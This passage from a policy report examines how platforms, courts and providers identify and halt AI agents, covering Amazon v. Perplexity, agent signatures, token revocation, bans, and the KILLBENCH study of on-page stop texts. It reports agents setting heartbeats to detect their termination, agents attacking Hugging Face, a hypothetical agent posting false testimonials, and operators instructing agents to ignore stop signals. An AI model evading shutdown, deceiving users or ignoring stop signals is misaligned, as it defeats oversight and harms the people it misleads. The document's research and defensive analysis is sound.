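Amazon argued that a customer's permission was not enough to let the Assistant into password-protected pages, because a website's owner decides who may enter them. It relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the company's service. Amazon also denied that the Assistant was just a browser feature, since Perplexity had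 compared it to an efficient human shopper. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) adds that Amazon objected to private account information passing through Perplexity's servers.

Perplexity replied that "the only relevant access" to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout. It also accused Amazon of trying to stop customers from avoiding its advertising.

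On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary ban while the case continued. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold on 16 March, so the ban never took effect.

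On 4 August, a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. The decision was the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges based their ruling on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

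The judges found the clearest account of this process in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), filed for EFF, Mozilla and three other groups. The brief's main technical point is that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

The panel therefore held that the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because in that case the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to criminal liability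 for using an agent.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the panel either. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges thought the claim that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price was weak and abstract, and they found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing.

The decision covers only the two hacking laws and the facts before the panel. Cooley notes that a company might still be liable if it controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly. The same agent could therefore be lawful in a browser on the customer's laptop but unlawful in a browser in its maker's data centre, even if it made identical purchases from both.

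The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's next attempt to restore the ban on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The panel's ruling stands, and the case has returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did, and that Amazon now relies on contract law. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, that would undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

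Amazon can also block an agent without a court order. It asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, a new AI assistant, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, and customers using it to shop saw a message saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's terms. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, so Amazon must have recognised it some other way. Amazon also alleged that Muse appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse used passwords and payment methods from secure storage, so it could not see them.

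The court has so far said that a platform can forbid agents in its terms and try to block them, but can't use hacking law against the maker of an agent like Comet's. The panel noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A platform may have claims against the customer instead, though few shops will want to sue their own customers. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against users too.

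Amazon has a better case for making agents identify themselves than for excluding them. If an agent orders forty kettles by mistake, the shop and the customer both benefit from a record that software placed the order. But identifying agents makes them easy to block, and Perplexity had good reason to expect that Amazon would block them.

The ruling would probably not help Ines. Her agent, Burr, also runs on a computer she controls, so by the panel's reasoning she is the person who accesses the platform. If the platform had told her to stay off it and she sent Burr back, a court might treat that as unauthorised access by her. Her intent would be harder to prove if Burr had opened a second account without her knowledge. Because the panel left other kinds of claims open, she could still face one over Burr's false testimonials.

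### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government acted much faster against a model provider. On 12 June 2026, citing national security, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Late that night, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

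The order reached beyond sales abroad, because American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A Canadian engineer in Chicago, for example, could also lose access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. Anthropic probably had no quick way to separate its customers by citizenship, which would explain why it cut off Americans too.

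Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic added safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and began restoring access on 1 July. In October, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the government's handling of new models had become a licensing system in practice.

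The order shows what such a measure would do if used to stop a misbehaving agent, although that was not the government's aim. Any agent that depended entirely on Fable 5 lost its ability to make new decisions that night, whether or not it was misbehaving. Agents with a backup model could continue. A provider that bans a single customer does far less collateral damage, but someone must first identify that customer.

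### What each route needs to know before it can begin

| Route | What the authority or claimant must know first | Time taken | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing the bot farm's domains | Which domains the accounts used, and a link to a crime | 12 days from affidavit to announcement | Use of the two domains; X suspended the accounts itself | The software and the people running it |
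| BOTS Act penalties | Who bought the tickets, and how they got around the limit | About four years from the law to the first case; the latest settlement came with the complaint | Nothing technical | The software, in other brokers' hands |
| The Moobot warrant | Which routers had the infection, and how to send them commands | The operation took place in January 2024, and the announcement came in February | Malicious files and the GRU's remote access | The GRU's hackers, and weaknesses that owners had not fixed |
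| Amazon's injunction | Who made the agent, and who legally "accesses" the site | About four months to win, and five more to lose | Nothing, because the order never took effect | The Assistant's shopping on Amazon |
| The export order | The provider and the names of its models | Hours | Two models, for every customer | Agents' programs, and all other models |

None of these routes can start from a suspicious post alone. Suppose a shopper reports Burr's testimonial to the FTC. A false customer review is deceptive advertising, so the agency has a legal basis to act, but it needs a defendant. It could use its investigative powers to demand records from the platform, then from the hosting company whose address appears in them, and so trace the post to Ines. That is a lot of work for one fake review, and the FTC would be more likely to do it for a company with thousands of them.

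The export order affected the most users and required the least information about each of them, because officials restricted everyone's access at the source. The BOTS Act cases were far more precise, but the FTC had to identify each broker and establish what it had bought.

An order to the company that rents Ines her server would fall between these extremes. A court could identify the server by its network address and the time of a post, without knowing who Ines was, and order the company to preserve the server's data and disconnect it. This would stop the program on that server without affecting the company's other customers, unless they shared the server or its address. But a judge would need a legal claim strong enough to justify the order and some evidence that the address belonged to Burr. If Ines had a copy of the program on her laptop, she could start it the same day, unless the court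 had also identified her and ordered her not to.

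## Identifiers and credentials for AI agents

Anyone tracing a post by Burr, the agent that promotes Ines's coffee grinders, has to start from a network address or an inbox and hope that some company kept records. The search would be much shorter if Burr's requests carried evidence of who runs it. Engineers and researchers have proposed several ways to provide that evidence, but each proves less than people tend to assume.

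### Four claims about an agent

Suppose a wholesaler's website receives a $300 order for spare parts for Ines's shop. The wholesaler might want to know whether software sent the order, whether it was the same agent that ordered last month, who is responsible if something goes wrong, and whether Ines authorised the purchase. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. Ines's own agent might order parts she never approved, and a thief with her password might place an order by hand.

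| Evidence | Software sent it | Same agent as before | This operator is responsible | The user authorised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Automated" label | Yes, if the label is honest | No | Only if it links to the real operator | No |
| Account name | A hint at most, such as a name ending in "Bot" | Same account, but perhaps different software | No, because anyone can choose a name | No |
| Network address | A hint, if a hosting company owns it | Weak evidence, because addresses change and people share them | It leads to a hosting company or a household | No |
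| Digital signature on a web request | The signer presents itself as software | Someone with a key from the same source signed both requests | It points to whoever controls that source | No |
| Delegated token | It can name the agent | Yes, if the agent keeps the same identifier | It names the user, who may not be the operator | Yes, within the permissions it lists |

X's label for automated accounts is fairly good evidence of automation, since people have little reason to call themselves bots, but a missing label isn't evidence either way. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a simple script can also use an authenticated agent identity, so even a signature doesn't prove that an AI model is involved. The difference between scripts and agents rarely matters to a platform whose rules cover both.

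### One signed web request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing the requests that software sends to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, describes how it works. The sender signs requests with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but can't produce new ones.

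Ines first publishes Burr's public key in a small file at a standard location on her shop's website. Before Burr requests a thread from a coffee forum, its program signs at least the forum's domain name and the address of Ines's site. It attaches to the request the signature, the site's address, an identifier for the key, and the times the signature was created and will expire. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

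The forum's server reads the address, fetches Ines's key file unless it already has a recent copy, and uses the right key to check the signature. The signature may be valid or invalid, or the forum may be unable to tell, for instance because Ines's site is down. Meunier and Major advise websites not to treat an inconclusive check as proof of honesty or fraud.

The proposal then leaves the forum free to decide what to do with the request. The forum might let Burr read but not post. Akamai, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block a bot whose signature is valid.

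A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published on Ines's site signed certain parts of the request. It doesn't establish who runs Burr, whether Burr is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It may not cover the text of a post either. If Burr's program signs only the two addresses, someone who obtained a copy of the request could reuse the signature on a different post to that forum until the signature expired. To tie the false testimonial to Ines's key, the program would also have to sign a digest, a short code computed from the text, which the proposal makes optional.

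Ines could also abandon her domain and sign Burr's next requests from a new one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

### Who signs, and who doesn't

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the first version of the draft, by Meunier and Major, on 1 September 2026. It expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it. According to *web-bot-auth*, a blog's guide to the protocol, the group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April, so it was months behind schedule when it published the draft.

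Companies began using Web Bot Auth before the standard was finished. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that OpenAI signs its agents' traffic, that an Amazon service for running agents signs by default, and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures, but it still calls the method niche on the open web. Google published instructions for websites in early May, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* (2026). Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company signs only some requests from some of its agents, and advises websites to keep checking network addresses as well.

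*The 2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 widely used agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven agents published a stable name and a list of network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was AI.

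These figures come from public documents, not from tests of the agents, so the researchers could have missed an agent that disclosed itself if its developer hadn't documented it. The index also predates some of the adoption that Lumar lists. It covers well-known products, but someone like Ines can assemble an agent that isn't on any list.

Developers have had good reason not to identify their agents. Manus, which identifies itself to Cloudflare, was the only agent that failed Wang and colleagues' test. Amazon wanted to block Perplexity's agent. The maker of Browser Use, another agent in the index, advertises that the agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

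Websites can give operators a reason to sign their bots by offering benefits in return. CHEQ, a security vendor, reports that signed bots can qualify for higher rate limits at Shopify, which hosts online shops. Such benefits can encourage signing without a legal requirement, but only among operators whose agents a website would welcome.

### An ID for each agent

OpenAI's signature confirms that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't identify the customer the agent was working for. If one customer's agent floods a forum, the forum can block all requests from ChatGPT Agent or ask OpenAI to find the customer.

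Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed a more specific identifier that would refer to one instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance history. The ID could include or link to other information, such as the company running the system, past incidents and any other instances that this one had created. If Burr started twenty helpers to post testimonials from separate accounts, an investigator could use linked IDs to trace any helper back to Burr.

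An attacker could alter an ID on its way to a website, forge one in a trusted company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption largely prevents alteration, and a digital signature lets the website detect a forgery. Attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent is harder to prevent, because the ID must be bound to what that particular agent sends.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes identity binding to connect an agent's ID to someone who can answer for the agent. This means verifying a person or company and linking them to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold their name and release it only under agreed conditions, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

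An ID could also carry certificates, for example from an auditor who has confirmed that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. Similar certificates for websites have worked poorly. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them, and a 2009 study by Edelman found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A badge for "verified" agents could fail in the same way, since dishonest operators have the most to gain from looking trustworthy.

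### Authority from a user

None of this shows that a user approved what the agent is doing. Today an agent often acts through its user's own login, and the website's records don't distinguish the two. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead. The user approves certain permissions, and the agent receives a token that names both the user and the agent. If a wholesaler later disputes an order, the wholesaler's records show whether the user placed it directly or through an agent.

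Suppose Ines gives this kind of token to a second agent, Hopper, which runs her repair desk. The token allows Hopper to order parts and write to customers. Hopper gives each task to a separate sub-agent. Each sub-agent needs a narrower token than Hopper's, so that the parts agent can't write to customers and the message agent can't spend money.

Hopper can get those narrower tokens in two main ways. It can request them from the server that issued its own token, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. With some kinds of token, it can instead add the restrictions itself and pass on the result without contacting anyone. This is faster, but the issuer may have no record of the sub-agents' tokens.

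The difference matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the parts agent orders a $30 part every ten minutes from 10:05. At 10:20 Ines notices that the parts are for the wrong grinder and revokes Hopper's token.

If the sub-agents' tokens depend on Hopper's, the wholesaler checks with the issuing server before each order and learns that Hopper has lost its authority, so it refuses the 10:25 order. The message agent also loses access, even though its work was fine, so a customer may miss a delivery notice. If the tokens are independent, the wholesaler checks only that the parts agent's token is genuine and hasn't expired. Hopper can no longer use its own token, but the parts agent can keep placing orders.

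| The parts agent's token | Orders after 10:20 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on Hopper's, and the wholesaler checks every time | 0 | $0 |
| Independent, expires at 6 p.m. | 46 | $1,380 |
| Independent, expires at 11 a.m. | 4 | $120 |
| Independent, good for ten orders in all | 8 | $240 |

An early expiry looks better than a limit on the number of orders only because this agent is slow. If it malfunctioned at 10:20 and ordered a part every second, the token that expires at 11:00 would allow 2,400 more orders, worth $72,000. The token for ten orders would still allow only eight. South recommends such limits for fast agents because nobody can guarantee that a revocation will reach every service in time.

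Dependent tokens also have drawbacks. If the issuing server goes down, a wholesaler that insists on checking tokens with it must refuse every agent. Many services save the result of a check for a few minutes to reduce the load, so a revoked agent can keep working until the saved result expires. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework partly solves this by letting one service notify others of a revocation almost immediately, but only if they have all adopted it.

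Revocation also leaves Hopper's registration in place, so Hopper might obtain another token. Permanent removal, which South calls de-provisioning, deletes the agent's identity. In a company, the system that manages logins would delete Hopper's record, cancel its credentials and send every connected service a notice to remove Hopper from its access list. Someone would also have to take over any files or accounts that Hopper owned. This is feasible where one company controls the systems, but the open web has no central record to delete, and a service that never receives the notice may continue to accept the agent.

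Even then, Hopper and its sub-agents are still running on Ines's server, where they can use any password or key that she forgot to cancel.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has begun to address the same problem for companies. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The centre asked for comments on the paper, which set no requirements. South also draws on older NIST guidance that separates the component that intercepts a request from the service that decides whether to allow it. This lets a company change Hopper's permissions in one place without rewriting every program that Hopper uses.

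### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Neither California's bot law nor Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires an agent to name its operator. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, because current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

The DseWiki case is a good argument for a requirement like this. If OpenAI had signed its agents' requests and the wiki had recorded the signatures, the moderator could have written to the company on the first day.

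Dishonest operators won't sign their requests, and a platform can't block all unsigned requests because people's browsers don't sign theirs either. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is a bot, a human or someone trying to hide.

A platform can limit unsigned software without identifying every human. It can require signatures on its API, where every caller is a program, and set limits on its website that few people would reach. Suppose a forum allows each unsigned account 30 replies a day and gives approved, signed agents a higher allowance. Someone who wants to post 10,000 unsigned replies a day then needs at least 334 accounts, which gives the forum more chances to find links between them. Chan and colleagues suggest that financial services could similarly slow down AI systems without IDs but still admit them.

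Burr's six replies a day would fit within these limits. Mandatory identifiers are much better for sorting cooperative agents than for exposing a deceptive agent that posts little.

A registry of operators threatens their anonymity. If someone ran an agent to publish evidence against an employer, a leaked or subpoenaed registry would expose them. If the registry also recorded where each agent went, it would contain a detailed history of each operator's interests. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* accepts that identity binding won't suit every use and calls for confidentiality rules where people use it. Meunier and Major advise operators to have keys represent a company or a role instead of a named individual.

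*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) offers a more thorough solution. A bot first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the operator is a registered company or charge $100. The bot can then prove to a website that the anchor endorses it without revealing which of the anchor's customers it is. The website issues a credential for a set number of requests and can enforce that limit, but it can't link the bot's visits to one another.

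This protects the whistleblower, but it gives up much of what an investigator needs. The website can't use this system to ban one particular bot or audit what that bot did, and even the anchor can't tell which requests came from which customer. An operator can also register repeatedly if registration is cheap. At $100 each, a thousand credentials would cost $100,000, which would deter most spammers, but the $100 fee would also deter some hobbyists who want only one. Rescorla and Barnes describe their design as an early draft that has not had significant security analysis.

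Critics also worry about the power of large companies. Cloudflare and Akamai each check traffic for many websites, so their decisions about which signatures to trust could determine whether a small operator's agent can use much of the web. South foresees a possible two-tier web, in which known agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. A shop could also use identifiers to exclude a competitor's agent.

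Web Bot Auth itself doesn't require anyone's approval. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and any website can check signatures without hiring Cloudflare. Rescorla and Barnes's design would prevent a website from singling out one customer of an anchor, though the anchor could still refuse to register someone. Neither design requires a website to admit an agent it has identified. If governments make identifiers mandatory, they should probably require the largest gatekeepers to publish their criteria for admitting agents and to hear appeals.

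A stolen key can get an honest operator blamed. If someone copied Burr's private key, the thief's requests would carry valid signatures that pointed to Ines, and a platform might blame her more confidently than it would if it had only a network address. Ines could remove the key from her website, but other sites would accept it until they refreshed their copies of her key file. The sample key file in Meunier and Major's draft lets sites keep a copy for a day, and the protocol has no faster way to cancel a key.

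Operators can reduce the damage from a stolen key by giving each agent its own key, replacing keys often and telling websites to refresh their copies of the public keys every few minutes. Investigators should treat a signature as a strong lead and ask the operator for logs before drawing conclusions. Stolen keys are still a weak argument against signing, because without signatures an impostor only has to type another company's name into the line of text that identifies their program.

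The case for compulsory identifiers is strongest for companies that run agents on their own servers, because they are few, easy to find, and able to sign every request automatically. A requirement for every home-made agent would be very hard to enforce against people like Ines, and would put the heaviest burden on hobbyists with nothing to hide. Payments deserve stricter rules for everyone, because banks already verify their customers and a mistake can cost someone money within seconds.

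## Stopping the agent behind the account

A platform may use a signature or a well-kept log to trace Burr's false testimonial to Ines, who sells the coffee grinders, but Burr keeps running until somebody stops it. Only Ines could stop Burr alone, because it may have started helpers that only she knows about. Anyone else needs several parties to act, preferably starting with the action that is quickest and easiest to reverse.

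### The order of a halt

| Step | Who has the power | What can go wrong | What would show success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit the account | The platform | The account belongs to a human, or the agent opens another | No new posts from it or from linked accounts |
| 2. Preserve records | The platform, host, model provider and operator, each for its own | Logs expire, or someone deletes them | Copies with exact times, stored out of the agent's reach |
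| 3. Contact the operator | Anyone who can find them | The wrong person, no answer, or a warning to a fraudster | The operator proves control and lists what the agent has started |
| 4. Revoke credentials | The operator, or whoever issued each one | A forgotten key, or a service that is slow to learn of the change | Every service refuses a test request |
| 5. Cut model access | The model provider, or the operator | A backup model takes over | The program gets no answers from any model |
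| 6. Stop the hosting process | The operator or the hosting company | The program restarts itself, or stops halfway through a payment | It stays off when the machine restarts |
| 7. Cancel scheduled tasks and sub-agents | Usually only the operator | A timer or a helper on another machine survives | Every scheduled time passes without activity |
| 8. Watch for return | The platform, host and model provider | The new account looks unrelated | No linked activity for longer than the agent's longest timer |

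Suppose a reader reports the testimonial at 2 p.m. and by 2:05 the platform has blocked new posts from Burr's account but left everything else in place. If the account turns out to belong to a person, the mistake has kept them from posting for an afternoon. The platform then saves the posts, login times and network addresses, and asks the hosting company and model provider to keep their records. It does this before writing to Ines because she could delete her own logs.

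If the platform writes to Ines and she cooperates, she can list Burr's accounts, keys, timers and helpers in a few minutes, which nobody else could do in a week. But if she is running a fraud, the message gives her time to move the program to another server, so a platform with good evidence of fraud should contact the hosting company and model provider first.

Revoking credentials and cutting off the model should happen within minutes of each other. If the posting token is revoked first, the model may respond by opening the sign-up page. Scheduled replies that Burr has already written can still go out if the model is cut off first.

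This order suits outsiders, who start with the account because it is all they can see. Ines can start by pausing the server, then copy the records and cancel the keys while nothing is running. Stopping the program before deleting its timers also keeps it from creating new ones while she works through the list. She must delete the timers before she restarts the server, and separately cancel any sub-agent's token that doesn't depend on Burr's. If an agent was in the middle of a purchase, she should also check her bank account before restarting it, because it may pay twice.

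Silence is weak evidence that a halt has worked. If an agent posts only at 9 a.m., its silence at 3 p.m. doesn't show that it has stopped. According to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, some of OpenAI's agents on DseWiki set up "heartbeats", or regular signals, to find out when they would be terminated. Operators can use the same method: they can have each agent report to them every minute, and investigate if the reports stop or unexpectedly resume. The DseWiki agents went quiet on 22 June but made more edits on 1 and 2 July, so anyone who had closed the case after a week would have missed them.

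An operator that can stop an agent may still decide not to. The same researchers' timeline, which draws on OpenAI's own report, records that a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to evaluations and decided they didn't need to stop the run. Twelve days later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

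### What a three-day delay costs

The early version of California's bot law would have counted a platform's decision as prompt if it came within 72 hours. In DseWiki, the researchers found about 18,000 agent posts, and six weeks passed between the agents' first attempt to edit a public wiki and the day they abruptly stopped. That is roughly 430 posts a day. At that rate, agents would make about 1,300 more posts during a 72-hour decision period.

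Edits to DseWiki surged above the average in the week from 16 June, when it received about 13,000, or nearly 1,900 a day. At that rate, a limit imposed after three days would let through about 5,600 edits, while one imposed after ten minutes would let through about 13. If a volunteer needs one minute to check and delete each edit, the cleanup would take 93 hours after the three-day delay and 13 minutes after the ten-minute delay.

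When a delay starts matters as much as how long it lasts. DseWiki's moderator first noticed the posts on 2 June, so even a decision that took 72 hours would have come eleven days before the surge. But the agents posted under many names, so limiting one account would have achieved little, and the wiki would have had to stop accepting edits from any new account. The site had received 20 edits in the previous decade, so a three-day freeze would have had about a one in 60 chance of blocking a genuine edit. On Wikipedia, the same freeze would turn away a great many newcomers.

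When the evidence is weak, temporary limits also block many real people. In the earlier example of a platform where 3% of accounts are fake, about 260 of every 1,000 flagged accounts belong to people. If each fake account posts 20 times a day, limiting all 1,000 accounts for three days prevents 44,400 posts and blocks people from posting for a combined 780 days, or 57 posts prevented for each day a person is blocked. In the example with rare AI agents, about 920 of every 1,000 flagged accounts belong to people. If each agent posts six replies a day, as Burr does, the same limit prevents about 1,440 replies and blocks people for a combined 2,760 days. That is about half a reply prevented for each day a person is blocked, which is too little to justify the limit unless the replies are dangerous.

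A temporary limit needs an end date even when the evidence is strong, because without one it becomes an unexplained ban. On an established account, the limit could lapse after 72 hours unless a staff member renews it and gives a reason.

### Google and the OpenClaw users

In February 2026, Google used its power as a model provider to suspend the accounts of some people using OpenClaw, the open-source agent program, mainly to protect its servers. Subscribers on plans costing up to $250 a month can use Google's Gemini models through Antigravity, its AI coding platform. Some gave their Antigravity login tokens to OpenClaw so that their agents could use Gemini at what Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* describes as a subsidised price.

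Around 12 to 14 February, users began reporting that Google was refusing their requests. A notice said they had broken the terms of service. According to PiunikaWeb, Google sent no warning email and offered no grace period or obvious way to appeal. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service and that Google needed to shut these users out quickly. According to VentureBeat, he accepted that some of them hadn't known about the rule.

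Google selected accounts by their traffic. In many cases, over 90% of it came through other tools, according to PiunikaWeb. That is a sensible test of whether someone is using Antigravity as intended, but some users complained that Google had made mistakes. In *Appeal for Account Suspension*, a thread on Google's forum, one user denied ever using OpenClaw. In *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, another said they had corrected the offending setting the evening before the block, and that the block had interrupted conservation work for a non-profit. Nobody has independently checked either user's claims.

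Users and Google disagree about how far the suspensions extended beyond Antigravity. Several people said they had lost their whole Google accounts, which would include their email and photos. *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (DeepakNess, 2026) describes one who had connected Gmail to OpenClaw but had not used Antigravity with it. Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had cut off only Antigravity. However, according to a support reply quoted in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, the suspension also affected Gemini CLI, a command-line tool, and any other service that used the same private API. That reply shows that the suspensions reached beyond Antigravity, but not that they reached Gmail. Some of the wider losses may have had a different cause, since the only account-disabling email that PiunikaWeb saw cited a policy violation and didn't mention OpenClaw.

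The support reply also said that a "zero tolerance" policy prevented Google from reversing the restriction. But on 27 February, Google announced that it was reinstating everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. It kept the ban on using those tools with an Antigravity login and recommended a separate API key instead.

Slowing these accounts down would probably have protected other customers just as well as suspending them. Google could have capped their requests within minutes, sent a warning and suspended only the users who continued. The suspensions also left OpenClaw running on its users' machines, where it could connect to another model. That didn't matter to Google, which wanted its capacity back and had no need to halt the agents.

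### OpenAI's bans in October

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts behind covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that both groups used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. The Russian operators used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They also secretly controlled a research organisation in Latin America whose local staff apparently worked in good faith. The Iranian operators pitched articles to online publications under the names of seven invented journalists, and OpenAI found nearly 100 published or republished articles.

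OpenAI chose which accounts to ban by investigating what the people behind them were doing, whereas Google relied on a traffic pattern. Investigation is slower (the Iranian articles had been appearing since July 2025), but it is much less likely to catch someone who misread the terms of service. No honest users are known to have complained about losing accounts in these bans.

The case for giving notice also differed between the two companies. A warning would have let most OpenClaw users disconnect the program and keep working, but it would have given the influence operators time to save their material and open accounts elsewhere. OpenAI published its findings and shared information with the authorities, but it did not name the publications that had run the Iranian articles, so their readers could not tell which articles to distrust.

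OpenAI's bans probably slowed the campaigns without stopping them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. The research organisation's local staff had produced much of its published material themselves. Losing ChatGPT makes those reports harder to write, but it doesn't close the organisation or withdraw its publications.

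Operators can also move to another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic exposed that year to the people behind one that OpenAI disrupted in 2024. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published a detailed report. Information from platforms helps too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation into scammers in Cambodia. OpenAI banned their accounts, passed identifying details to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for them to return.

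### KILLBENCH and stopping an agent with text

A website that can't identify an agent's provider or operator might try to stop the agent with text placed on a page for it to read. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, by Lee, Kim and Park, introduces a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test how often this works. The researchers gave agents 550 harmful instructions to carry out on test websites, covering eight kinds of task such as collecting personal details, harassment and looking for security holes. Each instruction used a known technique for getting around a model's refusals. The researchers put one of four stop texts on the second page that each agent visited.

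The stop rate is the share of agents that stopped as soon as they encountered the text, before doing anything harmful, excluding agents that had already refused the task. Averaged over the four texts and several kinds of agent, GPT-5.2 stopped 46.2% of the time, Qwen3.6 25.7% and Gemma 4 8.9%. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.5, altered to remove its refusals and available for anyone to download, stopped 19.0% of the time. The highest single result was 98.1%, for Grok 4.3 in an agent that could also see images.

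An operator can tell an agent in advance to ignore stop signals on web pages. When the researchers did this, even the most effective text stopped only 16.4% of agents. The uncensored model stopped in response to an ordinary legal warning only 0.16% of the time. Stop texts are therefore least reliable against the operators who most want their agents to keep going.

The texts also stopped agents that were doing harmless tasks. Lee and colleagues ran 250 such tasks with GPT-5.2 and compared the results with the share of all harmful tasks each text had stopped on the same model.

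| Text on the page | Harmful tasks stopped | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Most effective | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Second most effective | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Least effective | 6.1% | 48.4% |

Suppose 1,000 agents like these visit a shop and 10 are malicious. The second most effective text would stop about five of the malicious ones. It would also cut the number of honest agents finishing their tasks from about 780 to about 220, so the shop would lose more than 100 legitimate tasks for each malicious agent stopped. Lee and colleagues suggest placing such text only where harm concentrates, such as payment pages and account settings. That would suit a site that doesn't want agents on those pages, but a shop that welcomes agents as customers needs them to reach the payment page.

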